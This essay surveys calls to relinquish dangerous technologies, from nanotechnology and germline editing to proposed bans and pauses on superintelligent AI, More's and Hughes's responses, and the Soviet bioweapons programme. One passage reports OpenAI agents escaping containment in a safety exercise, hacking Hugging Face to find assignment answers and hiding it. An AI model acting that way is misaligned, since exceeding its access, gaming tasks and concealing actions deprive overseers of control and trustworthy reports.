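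In 1979 the US government won a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used unclassified sources and interviews, but under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone who has never seen a government file. The federal judge, Robert Warren, granted the order because he feared that a mistaken decision to allow the article could lead to nuclear war. Six months later a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government then dropped its case, and the magazine published the article. No higher court ruled on whether the ban was constitutional.

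Congress was more cautious in 1999, when it passed a law on instructions for making bombs and weapons of mass destruction. Teaching or publishing them is a crime only if the person intends them to be used for a violent crime, or gives them to someone knowing that the recipient intends to use them for one. The law does not cover a scientist who publishes a dangerous genome in good faith, the kind of publication Joy and Kurzweil objected to in 2005.

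Software is hard to classify as either speech or conduct. One federal appeals court held in 2000 that the Constitution protects source code as speech. Another upheld an order in 2001 against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. A trained AI model is a file of numbers that anyone with a copy can run, and the courts have not settled how much constitutional protection it has. The government could probably defend a ban on training such a model more easily than a ban on papers explaining how to train one. Joy seems to have seen the problem in 2000, when he suggested that separating speech from weapons might require a constitutional amendment.

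### Early calls to stop nanotechnology and genetic enhancement

The ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that campaigns on the social effects of new technologies, made the best-known call for a legal halt to nanotechnology. In its report *The Big Down* (2003), it asked governments to halt the commercial production of new nanomaterials while an open international process assessed their effects on health, the environment and society. A few months later, in *Size Matters!*, it extended the call to laboratory work with synthetic nanoparticles, until governments had adopted rules for handling them safely. Hughes described ETC's call as a moratorium on all nanotechnology research, which is broader than the proposal in *The Big Down*.

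ETC's proposed moratorium was almost the reverse of the Foresight Institute's guideline. It would have stopped a company from selling sunscreen with a new kind of nanoparticle, which Foresight would have allowed. It would have let a theorist continue designing an assembler, while Foresight would have forbidden a machine that could copy itself outdoors. ETC worried about products that people were already breathing in and rubbing on their skin, and about the power of the companies selling them. It also wanted a permanent international body to assess new technologies before they reached the market. Governments did not adopt the moratorium.

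In *Enough* (2003), the environmental writer Bill McKibben wanted societies to forbid germline engineering, which makes genetic changes that children would inherit. He accepted gene therapy that treats a patient without affecting the patient's descendants. He also hoped people would hold back from advanced robotics and nanotechnology, but he was much less specific about where to stop.

McKibben worried more about the loss of meaning than about extinction. He was a runner, and thought a marathon would mean little to someone whose parents had bought a body designed to run it. He also used a version of the collective-action argument, quoting the economist Lester Thurow. Thurow imagined that parents could add 30 points to a child's IQ, and pointed out that those who refused would have the stupidest child in the neighbourhood. Each family would feel compelled to buy the enhancement, and no child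 would end up ahead. Because a conscientious parent who refused alone would mainly harm the child, it would be kinder to ban the enhancement than to appeal to parents' consciences.

McKibben's argument is strong for advantages that matter only by comparison, such as a place at a selective university, but weak for resistance to disease, because one child's good health doesn't make another's less valuable. Cleverness is probably somewhere in between.

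The law has come closer to McKibben's line than to ETC's. A 1997 European convention already prohibited heritable changes to the human genome in its member countries. In late 2015 Congress used a clause in a spending bill to bar the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of new treatments that would involve a genetically altered embryo. Nobody can lawfully run such a trial without the agency's review, so the clause effectively prohibits them.

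### From outlawing general AI to a draft treaty

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015) surveyed ideas for handling artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the range of human abilities. It discussed two ways governments could relinquish the technology, by outlawing the research or by restricting the hardware. The computer scientist Anthony Berglas had proposed making new processors less powerful and destroying existing ones. The writer Gwern Branwen had noted that advanced chips come from a few very expensive factories, which are easy to regulate and hard to hide.

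Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected both approaches. They knew of no case in which people had permanently given up a technology with so many uses, and saw no theoretical reason to expect success. Permanence is a high standard, because a ban might need to last only until someone made the technology safe. Branwen's observation has held up better than their verdict, since the most detailed current proposals depend on controlling chips.

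Campaigners first asked for a temporary pause on advanced AI. In March 2023 more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The laboratories did not pause, and no government imposed one.

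In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had also published the 2023 letter, released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did people with opposing politics, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. A draft data centre bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the statement's two conditions for lifting the ban: "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

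The prohibition proposed in the statement is a moratorium, because the statement describes how the ban could end. The condition about public support is unusual. The recombinant DNA pause of 1974, for instance, depended on scientists' judgement alone. The statement does not specify who would measure the consensus, or whether a statute or a treaty should impose the ban. That vagueness probably helped it attract such different signatories.

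Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, made a more drastic proposal in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argued that developers train modern AI instead of designing it, and so cannot reliably choose its aims. In their view, a superintelligence with aims even slightly different from those intended would probably wipe out humanity in pursuing them, leaving no chance to try again. They concluded that a ban had to cover every country. They suggested making it illegal to keep more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and also wanted to outlaw the publication of research into more efficient AI techniques.

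Their colleagues turned this into a draft treaty. States would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research that would make AI more powerful or let people train it with less hardware. If this restriction were applied as a general ban on publication, it would conflict with the First Amendment in the United States. No government has adopted the treaty.

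### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the most ambitious American bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Sanders's announcement referred to a recent incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment during a safety exercise. The agents hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for an assignment and tried to hide what they had done.

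The bill combines several of the legal forms described above. It would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence and immediately pause work on advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes advanced AI as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell such systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before release. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

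Some employees of AI companies publicly backed the bill. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) quoted Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Cappelletti also judged that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress. It has not become law, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

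The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed a ban that was both permanent and "unilateral". Casar acknowledged that others, including people in the industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would have the new department work with the State Department to seek such agreements, but American companies would have to stop before anyone knew whether the negotiations would succeed.

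Any deal would also have to account for President Trump's views. In a speech to the United Nations that September, he condemned a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, because he thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake, so a treaty banning superintelligence in his sense would ban the entire field.

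The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders had already introduced in March, would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. It would limit growth in computing power but let companies keep using what they had. Senator Josh Hawley's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced systems. Representative Ro Khanna of California planned to include a temporary ban on "recursive AI" in a larger bill, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that Britain also has a bill to ban superintelligence.

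### Defining what is banned

Nobody can obey or enforce a ban on superintelligence without knowing which systems it covers. Legislators can set its scope by what a system can do, how much computing power went into it, or what its developers are doing.

A definition by capability comes closest to the actual danger, but its wording matters a great deal, as the Sanders bill shows. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. According to Stan, the text introduced three weeks later covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. That is a considerably higher bar. It is still unclear which humans a system has to beat. AI models already outperform the average person on many written tasks,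 but beating the leading expert in most fields is much harder.

The bill's alternative definition, a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, has a worse problem, because no one can safely test for that ability. Regulators would have to infer it from lesser abilities, and a developer might learn that a system met the definition only after building it.

Computing power is much easier to measure, and developers know in advance roughly how much they will use. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the number of words or word fragments in its training data, and then by six. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion fragments needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta released a model of about this size in 2024. Such a model would fall below the Sanders bill's threshold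 for the pause, but the draft treaty would prohibit training it.

Limits on computing power become less effective over time because developers keep getting better performance from the same amount of computing. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take less than 10²⁴ in a little over two years, which is below even the treaty's limit. Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover more and more harmless work. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to stop research on efficiency as well, although that means restricting knowledge.

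A definition by activity focuses on how developers might reach superintelligence. In November 2026 Casar called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that he wants a "skinny bill" on this in the next Congress and thinks some Republicans might support it. The restriction he described would be a moratorium, lasting until people had better control of the situation. He has not yet published the text of a bill.

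Casar's idea has the advantage of leaving most uses of AI alone, including the medical research he says he wants to protect. But developers already use AI to help write and test the software that trains its successors, and there is no obvious line between a helpful tool and self-improvement. If the law required a human to approve each experiment, a company could comply by having someone approve them all without review. If it prohibited any use of AI in AI research, it would outlaw ordinary programming assistants there. A workable rule would probably have to limit how much of the research AI may do without human direction, which would require a way to measure that amount.

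### Whether the bill would criminalise existing AI

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the Sanders bill would outlaw systems people already use. The bill lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and would ban developing, possessing, funding, deploying or internally using a system that showed even one of them. The traits include a system's ability "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, to get round restrictions and hack into computers, to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

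Schlangen's best evidence is the sponsors' press release, in which they said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". He concludes that, by their own description, the bill would make the leading laboratories' current models illegal. He also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Schlangen notes that people could argue about whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but that the word "automate" has no such qualification.

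Casar answers that the bill would not pause all AI. This is true of narrow systems, such as a program that only reads X-rays, but much less convincing for general chatbots. A chatbot does not have to be very capable to deceive someone, and the trait of deceiving humans, read literally, could cover models far too small for the pause to affect.

Supporters could answer more boldly that the bill is meant to cover the leading models. Sanders said that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. On this view, the sponsors listed the abilities of current models because those were their reason for acting. Schlangen also objects that the bill punishes what systems could do instead of harm they have done. But governments ban the possession of nerve gas because of what it could do, and waiting for harm makes little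 sense if the first serious harm might be irreversible.

That reply defends a ban on the most powerful current models, but not the way the bill is drafted. A pause on developing more advanced models is a much smaller demand than a ban on possessing existing ones, and Sanders's argument supports only the pause. The sponsors could fix much of this by specifying how well a system must perform on each trait and having the new department publish tests that developers could run.

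Schlangen's other main objection is that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. People are legally reckless when they knowingly ignore a serious risk. A company often discovers what a model can do only after training it, so an engineer might fear prison for an ability that nobody planned. Supporters can reasonably reply that a law limited to intentional violations would miss the case they fear most, in which a company knows it might build something uncontrollable but doesn't intend to. Clear tests would also help engineers, since it would be hard to call someone reckless if they had run the tests and followed the results.

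## Transhumanist calls for faster development or global regulation

Transhumanists had more to lose than most people from a ban on the technologies Joy warned about, because they hoped to use them to end disease and ageing. Two transhumanists took his warning seriously but responded very differently. Max More wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster, so that responsible people would have them before reckless or hostile ones did. James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, wanted a global regulator that could inspect laboratories and punish governments.

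### More's case for going faster

More published his essay in May 2000 on the website of the Extropy Institute, the transhumanist organisation he chaired. He called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling".

He thought relinquishment was unworkable because six billion people would never agree to it. Many of them badly needed the medical and material benefits, and governments would want the weapons and the defences. The world had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, although they are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. He therefore saw no hope of stopping every company, government and hidden group from working on things that are much easier to hide. In his view, adding coercion would only turn a "utopian fantasy" into a "frightening dystopia".

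More also thought a failed attempt at relinquishment would do harm. If responsible developers stop and others continue, the others gain powers that nobody else has or knows how to counter. He compared this to unilateral disarmament. He wanted faster work on ways to defend against nanomachines, disable engineered pathogens and limit a runaway AI. He also hoped people would gradually absorb machine intelligence into their economies and bodies, so that no separate population of machines would compete with them.

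Some of these judgements now look wrong. More called genetic engineering "an insignificant danger" compared with nanotechnology and AI, but nobody has built an assembler, and biologists are now trying to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria. AI has also improved much faster than any means of connecting it to a brain. These mistakes don't affect his main argument, which was about who would obey a ban.

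### The wager in numbers

More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and might earn an eternity in heaven. He thought Joy had skewed the argument by assuming that relinquishment would require little sacrifice and was likely to work. More considered the chance of relinquishment succeeding worldwide "practically zero", and thought partial relinquishment would "frighteningly increase the chances of disaster".

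He gave no other figures, but four quantities are enough to make the argument explicit:

- p₀ is the risk of catastrophe if nobody tries to relinquish the technology.
- p₁ is the risk if relinquishment succeeds worldwide.
- p₂ is the risk if only some developers give the technology up.
- q is the chance that an attempt succeeds worldwide.

An attempt leads to p₁ with probability q and to p₂ with probability 1 − q, so the risk of trying is qp₁ + (1 − q)p₂. If p₂ is above p₀ and p₀ is above p₁, trying lowers the risk only when

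q > (p₂ − p₀) / (p₂ − p₁).

Suppose the risk is 0.30 without relinquishment, 0.05 if relinquishment succeeds and 0.40 if it is only partial. Success would remove 25 percentage points of risk and partial relinquishment would add 10, so an attempt is worth making only if q, the probability of success, exceeds 0.10/0.35, or about 0.29.

The answer depends heavily on how much harm a partial success does. An attempt needs a 4 percent chance of success if a partial success raises the risk to 0.31, and a 44 percent chance if it raises the risk to 0.50.

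More and Joy disagreed about q, and probably also about p₂. Joy admired the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for anyone else, which suggests he thought partial relinquishment could make people safer. If p₂ is no higher than p₀, trying to relinquish a technology cannot increase the risk, however unlikely worldwide success is. That condition is plausible when the danger comes mainly from accidents, since fewer laboratories would mean fewer accidents. More's assumption is more plausible when the danger is a deliberate attack and defenders need the same technology as attackers.

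They disagreed less about p₀. More conceded that nanotechnology and AI were dangerous, although he thought Joy exaggerated the danger. He would have put p₁ higher than Joy did, because he expected a worldwide ban to bring authoritarian control, which could itself be a catastrophe.

The formula leaves out some ways to make an attempt safer. Countries could agree that nobody has to stop until enough of them have joined. If the negotiations failed, the risk would stay at p₀ instead of rising to p₂, and the attempt would take up little more than the diplomats' time. Countries that had already stopped could also resume if they caught a rival cheating. More's argument is therefore strongest against unilateral relinquishment and against treaties that a rival could break in secret. It also treats success as all or nothing, although a ban that covered every major laboratory but missed a few small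 ones might still prevent most of the danger.

### The cost of delay

The formula counts only the risk of catastrophe, so it leaves out what people lose when a useful technology arrives late. This loss was a large part of More's case. He called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity", already happening one person at a time. In his view, anyone who held back the cures would share responsibility for those deaths.

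The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) made a similar argument with a calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day. He assumed that the average person has 40 years left to live, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching a superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it still raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If the medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

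This calculation compares launching immediately with never launching, so it counts against a permanent ban much more than against a moratorium. When Bostrom allowed for safety research during a delay, the best delay was usually between zero and several years, but it was longer when the initial risk was very high and safety improved slowly.

The same reasoning can be used to quantify More's wager. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. If an attempt at relinquishment has an even chance of success, the illustrative figures above give a risk of 22.5 percent, 7.5 points lower than without the attempt. If the attempt also delayed a technology that would have prevented all 62 million deaths a year, ten years of delay would kill about as many of the people now alive as the attempt could be expected to save, so a five-year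 moratorium would be worth it but a fifty-year one would not.

Few technologies could prevent every death, however. Nobody relinquished nanotechnology or genetic engineering after 2000, and people still die of old age. A ban on Drexler's kind of nanotechnology would not yet have deprived any patient of treatment, though a ban on genetic engineering would have deprived many.

These calculations also count only people who are already alive. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom criticised Bostrom for this in *Full speed ahead!*, since extinction, unlike a delay, would also prevent all future generations from existing. Bostrom had stated this restriction and left the wider question for later work. Haggstrom also doubted that many people would accept a large risk of everyone dying for a chance of living to 1,000, and wanted a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone built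 a superintelligence.

More's most radical claim was that, for someone who valued the unfettered search for knowledge and human progress, relinquishment might not be the most ethical choice even if it improved the odds of survival. He found "mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate" and quoted Nietzsche in support. Mountaineers and test pilots risk their lives for things they value more than safety, but More's choice would also risk the lives of people who do not share his values and have not consented. It is risky even for those who do share them, because extinction would end the search for knowledge. The claim is more persuasive against a permanent halt to whole fields, which could leave humanity alive but stagnant, than against giving up a few designs.

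### The proactionary principle

More later turned his view into a general rule for deciding about new technologies, as a reply to the precautionary principle. That principle has many versions. A fairly strong one, stated in the Wingspread Declaration, calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even when scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

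More reversed that burden in *The Proactionary Principle*, arguing that people who want to restrict a technology should have to justify the restriction and count the benefits it would prevent. He drew on a 2004 summit whose keynote participants included Kurzweil, Freitas and Peterson. In the revised version (2005), he asks decision-makers to treat natural and technological risks alike, deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones, and set a date for reconsidering each decision. The writer Kevin Kelly took up the idea on his website, The Technium, where he argued that doing nothing also creates problems, some of which become visible only later.

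The principle is compatible with relinquishment because it allows proportionate restrictions when a harm has "both significant probability and severity". This is probably why Freitas, who wanted a legal ban on dangerous replicators, could take part in the summit without contradicting himself.

But More's rules conflict when a catastrophe is unlikely but irreversible. If an experiment had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, the expected loss would be about 80 million lives. The rules that favour measures with the highest expected value and give priority to irreversible harms would weigh against the experiment. Yet someone could argue that 1 percent is not a "significant" probability, or that the danger is hypothetical and should get lower priority than known diseases. More also wanted people to learn by acting and then repair the damage or compensate the victims. This works well for most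 technologies, including those that hurt people at first, but not if the first serious mistake kills everyone.

More applied the principle to Joy in an article in *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* (Hughes, Mulhall and colleagues, 2006). He argued that regulators are biased towards saying no. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug that harms children, the officials responsible may end up on the front page. If it blocks a drug that would have saved lives, the patients who die usually never learn about it. His example was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, but he wrongly suggested that the agency had approved it. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept it off the American market, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. The true story supports More's point about incentives, since an official became famous for refusing a drug, but her refusal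 was also correct.

### Dertouzos on predicting technology

Michael Dertouzos, who ran the computer science laboratory at MIT and was not a transhumanist, also objected to Joy's argument. In his MIT Technology Review column of September 2000, he argued that people can rarely tell where a technology will lead. Engineers built time-shared computers in 1963 to divide the cost of a $2 million processor among many users. The American defence department started the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, to avoid buying separate computers for its contractors. Both projects became important because they let people share information. Engineers developed radar for war, and it became essential to civil aviation.

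Kurzweil agreed that Joy was wrong about relinquishing whole fields, but he rejected this argument. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he replied that nobody has to foresee all the uses of a technology to see the danger in "every college biotechnology lab" being able to create a self-replicating pathogen. This seems right, because Dertouzos's examples show inventors failing to predict the most important uses of their technologies, not failing to recognise obvious hazards. His scepticism also applies to optimistic predictions. If nobody can predict the effects of a technology, More cannot be confident that nanotechnology will cure ageing.

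Dertouzos answered that good and evil lie in people, not in their tools. He thought the proportion of evil people stays about the same, so he expected the proportion of evil uses to stay the same too. But Joy worried about how much harm each person could do. Suppose one person in ten million would release a deadly plague if they could. If only a thousand people have the ability, the chance that at least one of them would do it is about 0.01 percent. If ten million have it, the chance is about 63 percent, even though the proportion of such people hasn't changed.

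Dertouzos accepted regulation and ethical guidelines as partial remedies, and wanted people to be "ready to stop, when danger is imminent". Stopping then may be too late if the danger comes from a machine or organism that multiplies on its own.

### Transhumanists divided over AI

More has since applied his argument to artificial intelligence. *AI Apocalypse* (2023) summarises his case against the six-month pause that campaigners proposed that year. He expected China and Russia to ignore it and perhaps use the time to catch up. He also worried about a "hardware overhang", in which chips keep improving or accumulating during a pause, so that developers can suddenly train much more powerful systems when it ends. He suggested some corporate confidentiality instead, to stop bad actors from catching up too quickly. This is a small concession to Joy, who also wanted to keep dangerous knowledge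 from some people.

In January 2026, More debated Eliezer Yudkowsky at an event held by the Human+ AI Project. Both men had been prominent on the Extropians mailing list, an early meeting place for transhumanists, and Yudkowsky had once promoted superintelligence enthusiastically. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), More again stressed that ageing would kill everyone alive and that AI could help prevent this. Yudkowsky wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke its rules.

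The formula explains how people with similar hopes could disagree so strongly. Yudkowsky thinks catastrophe is nearly certain if developers continue. If p₀ is 0.95, partial relinquishment can hardly make matters worse. Even if it made catastrophe certain, attempting relinquishment would be worthwhile with only about a 5 percent chance of success, provided success cut the risk to 0.05. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and his co-author Soares appear to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

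Another transhumanist, David Wood (2023), objected in *The rise of AI beware binary thinking* that More seemed to offer only two choices, either stopping AI out of fear or hurrying to get its benefits. Some years earlier, Hughes had tried to describe a third choice for the technologies Joy wrote about.

### Hughes's global regulator

Hughes accepted more of Joy's warning than More did. He thought even a slight chance of such a huge catastrophe deserved a serious response, and he pointed to accidents as well as weapons. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had instead created a form of mousepox that killed every mouse it infected.

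He nevertheless thought bans on whole technologies "cannot and will not be implemented", because governments and companies want the benefits. Bans would also hinder work on vaccines and on protection against natural disasters, including new epidemics and asteroid impacts. He welcomed codes of ethics for scientists and thought they might gain time, but said they could not bind a military laboratory or a terrorist.

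His alternative was a set of international agencies with several powers:

- They would inspect public, private and military laboratories, set safety standards and track dangerous materials.
- They would watch for outbreaks, using disease surveillance, the networks that fight computer viruses, and satellites that could detect the heat of escaped nanomachines.
- They would review some kinds of research before publication and remove dangerous details.
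- They could trigger penalties against governments that refused to cooperate, from economic sanctions to military force.

Hughes also wanted governments to pay for research on safer designs and defences. Companies have little reason to invest in preventing a catastrophe that may never happen, and even the American government's multibillion-dollar Bioshield programme had struggled to interest drug companies in vaccines against biological weapons. He proposed a special tax on firms that profit from risky technologies. Like Hughes, More wanted much of this defensive research, but relied on open societies and faster innovation to produce it.

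In terms of More's wager, Hughes's regulator is a less ambitious bet than a ban. Even if it worked, some risk would remain because research would continue. But if only some countries joined, they could keep working on defences, so a partial success would do less harm than a partial ban. Suppose the regulator reduces the risk from 0.30 to 0.15 if it succeeds worldwide, and raises it to 0.32 if only some countries join. The table compares it with the ban in the earlier example.

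| Chance of worldwide success | Risk after attempting a ban | Risk after attempting regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.12 | 0.18 |

On these invented figures, regulation is worth trying if the chance of success is at least about 12 percent, and it is a better choice than a ban unless the chance of success is above about 44 percent. This favours Hughes if worldwide agreement is unlikely. The case for his regulator is stronger still if it is easier to establish than a ban.

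### Whether a regulator is easier to get than a ban

Hughes's own evidence suggests that his regulator would be hard to achieve. He observed that the United Nations had failed to make Iraq, Iran and North Korea cooperate fully with weapons inspectors, and that the United States and Russia had refused "anytime, anywhere" inspections of their nuclear facilities. He also wrote, incorrectly, that the United States had withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. The Bush administration rejected a proposed inspection protocol but stayed in the treaty. This correction makes his regulator look more doubtful still, because the American government was willing to keep a ban on biological weapons but not to accept inspectors.

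His regulator would need inspections more intrusive than those for nuclear power, since a biology laboratory can be very small and AI research need not happen in any particular building. Governments that refused the milder inspections seem unlikely to accept these, let alone a body that could start a war against them. Hughes admitted that his proposal might sound as "quixotic" as abolishing the technologies. He replied that political change often surprises people, as the collapse of the Soviet Union had, which is true but could also be said in defense of a ban.

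Hughes's better argument was that regulation lets countries keep a technology's benefits. A poor country that refused to give up genetic engineering might still accept safety rules in return for vaccines and access to technology. Hughes pointed out that countries already police their own companies for breaches of foreign copyrights and patents, because they face trade sanctions if they don't. Governments will therefore accept some outside control if they get enough in return. Military laboratories are harder to control this way, because a government is less likely to give up a weapon it thinks it needs in exchange for trade.

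Governments could also set up parts of Hughes's system separately. A few countries could screen orders for dangerous DNA, fund defensive research or share information about outbreaks, and each step would help somewhat even if no other country joined. These parts are more attainable than a worldwide ban. The full regulator, with surprise inspections and military force behind it, is probably no more attainable than a ban, and nobody has created one in the two decades since he proposed it.

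### What the regulator would have to forbid

Hughes's agencies would have to forbid some research, because a regulator that could never refuse permission would only be an adviser. He endorsed the biologist George Church's idea that machines for making DNA should refuse to produce dangerous pathogens, and that manufacturers should sell the machines only to approved laboratories. Scientists elsewhere could not lawfully do the work. Factories for molecular nanotechnology would run encrypted software to stop their owners from making dangerous devices, and only vetted engineers could see the code.

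Hughes's system of reviewing and redacting papers would also limit knowledge, an aim that More had called "a frightening view" when Joy proposed it. Unlike the American advisory board that had approved publication of the 1918 influenza genome, it would cover private research and let authorities remove material.

No safety conditions would be enough for some projects. A competent regulator would have to refuse every application to make mirror bacteria, for example, at least until new evidence showed that they were safe. Hughes's proposal therefore required selective relinquishment, enforced by law, although he presented regulation as the alternative to relinquishment. His proposal might be more coercive than Joy's list of August 2000, which included international control of dangerous experiments but did not mention military force.

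More feared that such a body would impose the strictest country's rules on everyone, while terrorists would never submit their devices for approval. Hughes feared instead that companies would weaken it, citing complaints that the Codex Alimentarius, which sets international food standards, consulted corporate representatives far more than public health advocates. Both could be right about different technologies, since a regulator might be too strict with an unpopular new treatment and too lenient with a profitable product. Hughes relied on unions, campaigners and a free press to expose dangerous work and resist corporate pressure. But he thought the main threats came from secret military programmes and groups hidden in closed societies, where these watchdogs have the least power.

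## Whether renunciations by states have held

More and Hughes both thought the world would never give up a whole technology. They were probably right about whole fields, but states have often renounced something narrower, such as one kind of weapon or one medical procedure, and continued the science behind it.

### The American renunciation of 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, which the United States had been developing since the Second World War. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things make. Scientists could still study dangerous germs to develop vaccines and other defences. The army destroyed its stocks over the next few years, but the CIA secretly kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, which a Senate committee exposed in 1975.

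Joy called this "a shining example of relinquishment". In his account, the government realised that biological weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so developing them would eventually help rogue nations and terrorists. The United States also gave up little. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, and the wind can carry them back to the attacker. The country kept its nuclear weapons, a far more reliable deterrent, and roughly 30,000 tonnes of chemical weapons.

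Secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a mass scale, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. The article suggests that Nixon wanted to persuade other countries that the weapons had little military value, so that poorer states would not acquire a "poor man's atomic bomb". He was also under heavy criticism for using herbicides in Vietnam. If this is right, biological weapons were worth little to the United States mainly because it had nuclear weapons, and a country without them might value biological weapons more.

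### The convention and the secret Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 turned the American decision into a general rule. Its members may not develop, produce or keep germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons designed to deliver them. The treaty has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

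The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and joined it. At about the same time, its leaders secretly decided to expand their biological weapons programme, which dated from 1928. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places the decision between 1969 and 1971. The old programme had used germs found in nature, which the new one would genetically engineer into better weapons. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug company. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories in the programme.

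The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a 900-page history by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, who interviewed about a dozen of the programme's former scientists. One project tried to combine a bacterium with a virus, so that treating a patient with an antibiotic to kill the bacterium would release the virus. Another altered the surfaces of germs so that standard tests would not detect them. It was the largest biological weapons programme any country has run, though the Soviet Union never finished the missile warhead meant to carry its products.

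Outsiders' one strong clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme came in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. The full scale of the programme emerged only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the work to stop. Under Vladimir Putin, officials have gone back to saying the programme was purely defensive. The military laboratories remain closed to outsiders, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not rule out that parts of the programme survive.

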